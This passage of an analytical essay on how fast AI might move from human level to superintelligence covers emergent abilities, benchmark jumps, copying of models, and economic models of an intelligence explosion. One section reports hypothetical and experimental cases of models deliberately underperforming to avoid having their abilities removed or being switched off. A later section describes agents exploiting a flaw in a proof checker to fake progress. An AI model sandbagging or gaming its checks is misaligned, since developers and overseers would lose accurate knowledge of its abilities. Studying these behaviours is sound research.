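Language models also provide evidence of jumps. In the comments on the 2021 debate, one reader pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that perplexity had not let anyone foresee what GPT-3 would be able to do. A slight improvement in perplexity might separate a useful model from a toy, without any visible break in the trend. Yudkowsky suspected gradualists of dodging the question by pointing to smooth trend lines whenever the abilities people care about move in leaps. Christiano offered to make gradual predictions about those abilities too, whether Yudkowsky wanted to measure them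 in jobs, money or test scores.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers or unscrambling words, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved abruptly. Wei and colleagues warned that strict scoring might be hiding gradual improvement.

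A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the apparent suddenness came from how the tests were scored. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of sudden improvement occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement became gradual. They also made image-recognition networks appear to improve suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

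Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 17 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

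Raising accuracy from 75% to 85% barely changes the final column, but raising it from 90% to 99% increases the final column from 12% to 82%. Steady progress in the number of correct steps would therefore look like a sudden new ability to someone who saw only completed tasks.

Both would be right, and an employer might care only about completed tasks, since a partly correct bank transfer or surgical operation is of little use. Still, anyone who has measured performance on the individual steps can predict this kind of leap. The leap also becomes less abrupt once a model can notice and correct its own mistakes, because one error no longer ruins the whole task.

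Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their average error in predicting text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Particular skills can therefore have real thresholds, but AI as a whole would jump to human level this way only if a great many skills crossed their thresholds at about the same time.

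### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

AI scores on two recent benchmarks rose from almost nothing to high levels within months. One is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

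The benchmark changed between the two scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) has 43 problems, down from 50, after corrections that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Because of such errors, a model could have lost marks for correct answers on the original version. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, about 29 sound problems would remain. A score of 5% on the original means two or three problems solved, which is roughly 10% of those 29 at most. The corrections therefore account for only a small part of the rise.

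All-or-nothing scoring explains more of the rise, but the models also improved substantially. If each problem worked like the 20-step task above, a rise from 5% to 97.6% would mean going from one wrong step in seven to about one in 800 in fourteen months. That improvement may have come in several steps, since several generations of models appeared during that time and the best score on the broader Epoch index rose at about its usual rate.

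Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a player has to work out what to do without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the benchmark was released. The foundation later measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 3 September).

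On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. OpenAI had designed that harness's memory features, so the foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others. The 37-point difference came entirely from the harness. Part of an apparent leap in a model's ability may therefore come from people learning how to use it.

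The effect of training effort is harder to separate out. Little work has been done on a new benchmark, so the first serious attempts can make rapid gains. Once ARC-AGI-3 was public, companies had an obvious reason to train on similar games, but they haven't published enough about their training to show how much this contributed to the rise in scores. AI Impacts' test can't settle whether the rise was a discontinuity either, because the benchmark was new in March and there was no earlier trend to compare it with.

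These cases show that a score near zero is poor evidence that an ability is far away. Anyone who relied on ARC-AGI-3 in March to judge how soon AI would cope with unfamiliar games had about five months' notice before it did.

### Ability that a system hides

An AI might also keep its score low on purpose. Yudkowsky imagines a system that wants to destroy humanity, with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, and expects people to switch it off if they learn how close it is, its best strategy is to act less capable for a year. Outsiders would see its progress slow and then jump enormously, although its ability had grown smoothly throughout.

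Meinke and colleagues (2024) observed a mild version of this in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They gave models arithmetic tests and documents indicating that a high score would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Several models deliberately scored lower. The researchers designed the tests to elicit this behaviour and detected it, so the result is evidence that models can underperform on purpose, but not that they have distorted the public record of what AI can do.

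Gradualists can answer Yudkowsky here as they answer his other arguments. An AI that hides its ability badly should appear before one that hides it perfectly, and people would catch the first one. Training also rewards good performance, and competing companies would all have to be fooled at once. These replies are reassuring as long as somebody is looking for concealment and the early attempts are clumsy. They would be much weaker if a model learned to recognise tests before it had given itself away.

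### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted a prediction whose outcome would support one of their views before the world changed beyond recognition. They eventually found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six difficult problems for school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold under contest conditions at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem.

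In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025, which caused some confusion about the deadline, but a clarification on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* favoured the stricter condition that the AI had to exist before the contest. The market resolved as yes, and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a comment on his post.

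Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held, but only narrowly. In 2024, DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, the hardest for the human contestants. However, his rules substituted problem 3 whenever problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as happened that year, and the systems failed to solve problem 3. They also took up to three days on some problems, far longer than the contest allows. In 2025, neither company's model solved problem 6.

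Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit the winner should get. He treated his own forecast that an AI would win gold as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability, so under Christiano's rule someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. He later moved the rule to a footnote, accepting that neither of them had studied the question carefully enough to justify so large a change.

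He had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but he warned that it would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem-proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Both men had thought gold unlikely, while one commenter gave it 30% and the prediction market had at one point been at 58%. The result therefore supports people who expected fast progress more clearly than people who expected a jump. The two had also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too would risk being badly wrong, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

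## Why matching humans may already mean surpassing them

Many people expect AI to surpass humans soon after matching them because it would speed up AI research. This could happen even if people did all the research themselves, because human ability may cover only a small part of the range that machines move through as they improve. Machines also acquire skills in a different order from people, and their owners can make copies of them.

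### From the village idiot to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasts two ways of drawing intelligence as a line. The everyday line runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On his own line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He argues that the two men's brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, with at most minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

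If Yudkowsky is correct, an AI that moves steadily up the scale of intelligence will spend a long time below the human range and very little time within it. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an example in which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

However, the similarity of human brains is weak evidence that the range of human intelligence is narrow. AI Impacts rejects the inference in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, and *The range of human intelligence* explains what is wrong with it. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability no matter how hard it was to improve on the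 human brain. A brain-dead patient's brain often has much the same structure as a healthy one, but nobody would conclude that an AI that matched the patient was close to matching a healthy person.

AI Impacts also has some evidence that the human range is wide. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. An AI that matched a mediocre scientist could still be far from matching a great one, although some of the tenfold gap may come from training or persistence instead of intelligence.

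Slate Star Codex considers the possibility that humans are as exceptional in intelligence as whales are in size, so far beyond other animals that the differences among humans are also enormous. Steady progress in AI would then take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution produced humans from ape-like ancestors fairly quickly, so a wide human range would also suggest that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists.

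### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts tested the idea by timing how long machines took to get from weak human performance to the best. The fullest record is for chess, where players have Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about ten times the opponent's score. A beginner is rated around 800, and the highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was 2882. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program played at about beginner level in 1957, and the program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006. The 1957 rating comes from a chart that gives no source, so the starting date is rough. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match didn't prove it was the stronger player overall.

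*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the end of the crossing in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player. The dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* are less reliable because they rest mostly on Wikipedia articles that disagree in places. The table also includes the video game StarCraft (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020) and classifying photographs (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

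| Task | From first attempt to beginner | From beginner to about the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987–2017) |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years (1956–1994) |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years, to high professional level |
| Recognising images | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) |

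The games are evidence against Yudkowsky's diagram. The first complete chess program already played at a beginner's level, so almost all the progress up to 2006 took place within the human range. Image recognition fits his diagram much better, because machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to pass a trained one.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of people. The best chess players have studied since childhood and compete with thousands of others who have done the same. In the image-labelling test, the untrained group was five people who tried the test themselves, and the expert was the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred pictures. The expert had an error rate of 5.1%, and a 2015 system had 4.5%. Nobody devotes a career to labelling these photographs, so people might be able to get below 5.1% with more training. Much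 of the gap between beginners and champions in Go also comes from practice. If everyone had trained equally hard, the human range would be narrower and machines would have crossed it sooner.

Evolution may explain some of the rest. All people are good at seeing, so even an untrained person sets a high standard, but our ancestors never needed to play chess. Slate Star Codex compares a human chess player to a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. To get a calculator, she builds a very slow one out of blocks inside the game. This theory doesn't explain driving, which depends on sight and coordination, yet by 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

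The methods chess programs used also affected how fast they improved. Early programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth, and each further move multiplied the work. Exponentially faster computers therefore produced only steady gains, averaging about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006. An experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* suggests that computing power accounts for 30–50% of more recent progress and better algorithms for the rest. How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on how fast it is improving as well as how wide the range is.

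The full crossing times overstate the interval, because it starts with skilled people rather than beginners. A professional chess player is rated about 2200, and a program improving by 43 points a year would need about 16 years to get from there to Rybka's rating. The introductory site AISafety.info emphasises that in both chess and Go, machines went from matching the best players to being far stronger within years. In October 2017, five months after AlphaGo beat the top-ranked human, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. The best chess program of July 2020 was rated 3558, high enough that it would be expected to score about 98% of the points against Rybka.

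AI has crossed the human average much faster on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. People average 60%, while the best AI score rose from 3% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. Passing the average doesn't mean passing the best people, and a month later leading models still scored close to zero on the next version, ARC-AGI-3.

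### Ahead at most tasks before level at all of them

The two ARC tests suggest that AI may never be at human level in everything at once. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system with roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of those tasks, because current models already are.

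Suppose AI passes skilled people at translation in 2023, programming in 2026, mathematics in 2027, managing a long project in 2032 and learning an unfamiliar job in 2035. It reaches human level across all five only in 2035. By then it has had twelve years to improve on human translators and nine to improve on human programmers, so there is no year when it is roughly equal to people at everything.

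Mixtures of this kind may explain some of the long crossings of the human range. Slate Star Codex suggests that self-driving cars had superhuman reflexes but coped badly with ice and stray animals, so their overall performance averaged within the human range. The post calls it surprising that such averages fall there so often. A reader pointed out that people arrange contests with machines only where both sides have a chance, so nobody races a computer to fill in a spreadsheet.

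In 2026, AI's strengths already go far beyond what one person could do. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Other AI systems found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. AI also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check.

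Genewein and colleagues also list clear weaknesses, including learning continuously, handling very long tasks and planning reliably. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before release, so a model that may write a research-level proof won't remember next month what a colleague taught it today, unless someone saves the lesson and gives it back. Models also still make up facts, and instructions hidden in a document can divert them from their task.

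A single weakness can limit how much an AI gets done, even if it surpasses people at other skills. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person but loses track of a project after a week still needs a human manager, who limits its output. Once AI could manage projects, that limit would be gone, and its overall usefulness could rise much faster than its management skill. Uneven ability therefore makes a long period of equality less likely, though it doesn't make the first human-level AI superintelligent, since its weakest skills have only just caught up with people's.

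### Kelly's objection to a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that minds combine many kinds of thinking in different proportions, so intelligence is not a single quantity. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it has hidden thousands of nuts. On this view, AI cannot be placed on a single scale from mouse to Einstein, and "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning.

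Ranking minds on a single linear scale leads to odd results. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example of "narrow AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term for systems that perform one specific function at human level or better. These systems rank below people on the scale, even when they outperform people at that function, because people can do so many other things. Anyone who uses the scale has to decide how much weight to give breadth relative to skill.

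The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a loose guide, summarizes an agent's ability in a single number. It is the agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, and it includes countless tasks that no one cares about. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system's abilities may still be very uneven compared with a person's.

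Kelly is probably right that no single scale captures intelligence, and this weakens Yudkowsky's diagram. But AI doesn't need to rank higher on such a scale to surpass people in ways that matter to them. A law firm choosing between an AI and a junior lawyer only needs to know which does the work better. If AI were better at most of the tasks people value, including science, engineering, negotiation and persuasion, its effects would be much the same even if no one could combine those abilities into a single score. How the abilities were weighted would matter only while people still did better at a large share of valuable work. Kelly's view also makes a long period of parity harder to imagine. If minds differ in many independent ways, a machine that learned so differently from people is unlikely to match them in all of those ways at once.

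### One trained model, a million workers

It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a skilled worker, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Training an AI model is expensive, but the result is a file that its owner can copy and run on the same computers that trained it.

A rough calculation shows how many workers this might produce. Models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and using the finished model takes 2. Training takes more operations because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter after the model processes each piece of text.

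Suppose developers train a model with *N* parameters on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Their computers must perform

6*N* × 30 trillion ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 20.8 million × *N* operations a second.

Running the model takes 2*N* operations per token, so the same computers can produce about 10.4 million tokens a second. If one worker needs 10 tokens a second, roughly three times the speed of ordinary speech, the computers can run about one million workers at once. This number doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs more operations per token but also more computers to train it in the same time.

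Other assumptions do change the result, as the following variations show.

| Assumption changed | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| None | 1,040,000 |
| Each useful token requires nine more of private reasoning | 104,000 |
| The computers are a third as efficient in use as in training | 347,000 |
| Training takes 300 days, on a third as many computers | 347,000 |
| All three of these changes | 12,000 |

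Even the lowest figure is as large as the staff of a big research organisation. The estimates also leave out some factors that would raise them. The copies can run around the clock, so each works about four times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week. Developers also now spend a lot of compute on training through trial and error, which requires more computers than the formula assumes. The most doubtful assumption is that 10 tokens a second from the model are worth as much as a person's work. If the model needs constant correction, the number of copies is a poor guide to how much they can achieve.

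The owner could also run fewer workers at higher speed, as far as the chips allow. Instead of a million workers at normal speed, the computers might run 100,000 at ten times the speed, each doing a year's thinking in about five weeks. The number of workers would also grow as computing became cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if AI never became more capable.

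Copies can also share what they learn. A million of them would accumulate more than 2,700 years of experience in a day, and if they were identical, their developers could combine the lessons into one update for all of them. Current models get much less from this, because developers have to collect the experience and train the model again. Recordings of other workers' decisions also don't always contain enough information to teach a model to make good decisions itself.

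Whether a million copies of a human-level AI would amount to a superintelligence depends on the definition. Bostrom's excludes groups, but Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to finish in a tenth of the time or less. Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 years of work over that decade, while a million copies would put in a million years of work in one year.

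But hours of work are a poor measure of discovery. A million copies of a mediocre physicist might achieve less than ten excellent physicists. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, while identical copies may all miss the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much such a group gains from its size. Copying would let AI surpass people in the amount of work done very soon after matching them, but it might not produce better ideas.

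### Four routes and their limits

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. The most predictable is to keep increasing compute, data and model size. Genewein and colleagues estimate that chips improve about 1.5-fold a year, spending on them grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply "effective compute" by about 11 each year, which they round down to 10. If the trend lasted a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. However, each equal gain in ability might require many times more compute than the last, which would make progress much slower.

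The second route is a new kind of algorithm, which nobody can forecast. The third is to organise many human-level AIs into companies, markets or research groups. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so such an organisation would need fewer layers of management than a human one. The fourth is AI that improves AI, which could speed up progress on the other three.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human level, at least when many systems work together. They don't say how long the transition would take. They list seven possible obstacles: too little good data, rising demands for money and resources, the limits of neural networks, research that gets harder as a field matures, difficulty forming new concepts, difficulty judging superhuman work, and deliberate slowdown by governments or the public. Each has a possible remedy. For example, developers who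 run out of human writing may be able to generate training data in simulations.

Difficulty forming new concepts could keep a single AI close to human level. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, suggests that models trained mainly on human writing may only be able to recombine ideas people have already had. In the report's thought experiment, a modern model is trained on just as much text, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that this model would arrive at general relativity. Even so, many copies of an AI working quickly might accomplish far more with existing ideas than any person could.

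The problem of judging superhuman work may be harder to get around. Developers improve AI by scoring its answers, and people can't easily score work they don't understand. Automatic scoring can be fooled. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a fault in the proof-checking software that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A developer who relied on the scores would have mistaken the trick for progress.

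Even a superintelligence would face physical and mathematical limits. It couldn't send information faster than light or play provably perfect chess, which would require searching an impossibly large number of positions. These limits are too far above human ability to keep AI at our level. The time experiments take is a more immediate constraint, because faster thinking doesn't speed up chemical reactions or biological processes. If a drug trial has to follow patients for two years, a million copies of an AI researcher couldn't shorten it.

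## How AI that improves AI could shorten the interval

Copying lets a developer fill its computers with AI workers, but once the computers are full, the workforce stops growing. If those workers do AI research, they may be able to raise the limit themselves by getting more work, or better work, out of the same chips. Good's 1965 argument treated an explosion as the certain result. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

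1. AI becomes able to do all, or nearly all, of the research that improves AI.
2. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or better ones.
3. This larger workforce improves the software faster than further improvements get harder to find.
4. Nothing else that research needs, such as computing power for experiments, holds the work back.
5. The process lasts long enough to take AI from human level to superintelligence.

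In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence for such a process preliminary but strong enough to justify urgent preparation. Their co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because a laboratory can use a better program almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

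### A model of the feedback

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. In the version for AI, *A* stands for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given computer can do, and *R* stands for research effort:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce helps, and it is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become to find. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling the workforce makes progress about 52% faster, while doubling the efficiency already achieved makes it about 29% slower.

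As long as people do the research, better software doesn't enlarge the workforce. A fixed staff would make slower and slower progress, so companies have to keep hiring. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of *A* = *c*′ × *A*^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β, called *r*, measures the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when researchers double their cumulative effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Progress keeps a constant rate if *r* equals 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the example, *r* is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency makes progress about 7% faster. If λ were 0.4 instead, *r* would be 0.8 and each doubling would make progress about 7% slower.

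The table shows how long repeated doublings take if the first one after AI takes over takes two months.

| Doublings of efficiency | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (32-fold) | 9 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 10 (about a thousandfold) | 15 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| 20 (about a millionfold) | 22 months | 40 months | 84 months |
| 30 (about a billionfold) | 26 months | 60 months | 195 months |

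Only the *r* = 1.2 column describes an intelligence explosion, but the three columns are not far apart over the first ten doublings. If ten doublings are enough to get from human level to superintelligence, the interval is 15 months with an explosion and 28 months without one. So even without an explosion, parity between humans and AI may not last for decades.

Nobody knows how many doublings the interval requires, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough guide. It uses Epoch's data to estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the compute behind it grows 2.7-fold, which is about 4.5 points per doubling. If software gains count the same as extra compute, ten doublings would add about 45 points, slightly more than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Another gain of that size beyond human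 level might be enough for superintelligence or might fall well short.

The two-month starting point matters as much as *r*. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so starting at two months means assuming that research becomes slightly more than twice as fast when it is handed over to AI. If the handover brought no immediate speed-up, ten doublings would take 34 months at *r* = 1.2 and 63 months at *r* = 0.8. If it made progress ten times as fast, ten doublings would take just over six months even at *r* = 0.8.

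The model also assumes that the number of chips stays fixed, which makes the fading case look slower than it would probably be. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. More chips can run more AI researchers, even if the software stays the same. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, chip growth at that rate would keep progress from fading, and efficiency would settle into doubling about every 1.7 months. Progress would stay very fast, without exploding, for as long as companies could keep buying chips at that pace and nothing else held the research back.

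### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers have to estimate *r* from years when people did the research. If research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort doubled every two years and efficiency doubled every year, *r* would be 2.

The best data come from chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated *r* for computer chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A value of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above that estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the evidence on software in general as inconclusive. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a figure of about 1.25, taken from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's results for several kinds of software.

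Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, studied three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval rules out progress that fades. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also conclude from past research that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a related model by Davidson and Houlden (2025), AI's share of the research can grow as AI becomes more efficient, so AI doesn't have to take over all the research at once.

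Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The value of λ in this calculation is surprisingly high. Doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers duplicate one another's work. *r* depends on the ratio of λ to β, but the acceleration depends on the difference between them. If both were half as large, *r* would still be about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

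The data behind the estimates are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a subfield. This count misses people in neighbouring fields and gives brilliant and mediocre researchers equal weight. Existing estimates for AI use training efficiency, although the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently finished models run. Compute also grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better software may have come from larger computers, which would make the estimates of *r* too high.

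Other omissions would make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better use of tools, and they usually ignore the value of smarter researchers as opposed to more of them. An AI that becomes excellent may add far more to research than a count of workers suggests. Nobody knows the sizes of these opposing errors, so the estimates make an explosion plausible but don't establish that one would happen.

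### Experiments need compute

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, and the tests use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training runs of its models, and the other 90% went to experiments. If a laboratory suddenly had a million researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might have to wait for results.

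How serious this would be depends on how well additional researchers can substitute for additional experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce compute by choosing its experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, scarce compute eventually limits progress, however many researchers are added.

Suppose researchers and compute contribute equally to research at first, and the laboratory then adds researchers without limit while its compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double. If σ is 0.8, it can rise at most 16-fold, which at λ = 0.6 makes progress about five times as fast. If σ is 0.9, it can rise at most about 500-fold, so even limited research effort would allow a very large speed-up.

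*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, only the researchers' share of λ counts. With a share of two-thirds, the example's λ of 0.6 counts as 0.4, which lowers *r* from 1.2 to 0.8. If σ is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if improvements get easier to find over time. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could produce one too, and nothing in the history of research suggests that such a team can.

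Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The answer depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Researchers often test an idea on small models and extrapolate to large ones. If that keeps working, more efficient software will allow more experiments on the same chips. But if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, more efficient software doesn't help, because the largest runs grow too. Chan and colleagues say the limited data would then rule out an explosion from software alone.

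Eth and Davidson think laboratories could find ways around the shortage. Better researchers might predict more from small tests, stop failing experiments sooner, or concentrate on methods that need less testing. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on AI researchers having good judgement as well as large numbers, because large numbers of researchers running badly chosen experiments would only lengthen the queue.

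Another difficulty is that many algorithms help only at large scale. The transformer, for example, improves large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough training compute to use them, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop improving no matter how good its researchers were. They also suggest that the historical pattern may have arisen because developers expected their computers to keep growing and so looked for methods that suited larger ones. Developers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for different methods.

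Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Without much new text, AI can still improve more easily at AI research than in most fields, because it can try a change to a program, measure whether training got faster and learn from the result. Biology offers fewer such quick tests, so AI might improve rapidly at AI research and more slowly at medicine.

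### Tasks that only people can do

A few remaining weaknesses in AI can limit how much it speeds up AI research. Suppose AI takes over 90 days of work in a 100-day research project, but the other 10 days still need a person. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 10 days, so the speed-up could be at most tenfold. The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases.

| Share of the work that people must do | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
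|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast overall | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

This objection is strong against inferring a hundredfold speed-up from AI that writes code a hundred times as fast, but weaker against the feedback argument, in which the human share of the work keeps shrinking. A tenfold speed-up at a 10% share may let the laboratory build the AI that reduces the share to 1%.

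*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how quickly AI research must shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do for an intelligence explosion to occur. In its model, AI research must at the same time make computing more efficient, fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Extra progress on one can't make up for too little on the other, because the slower of the two limits the overall pace.

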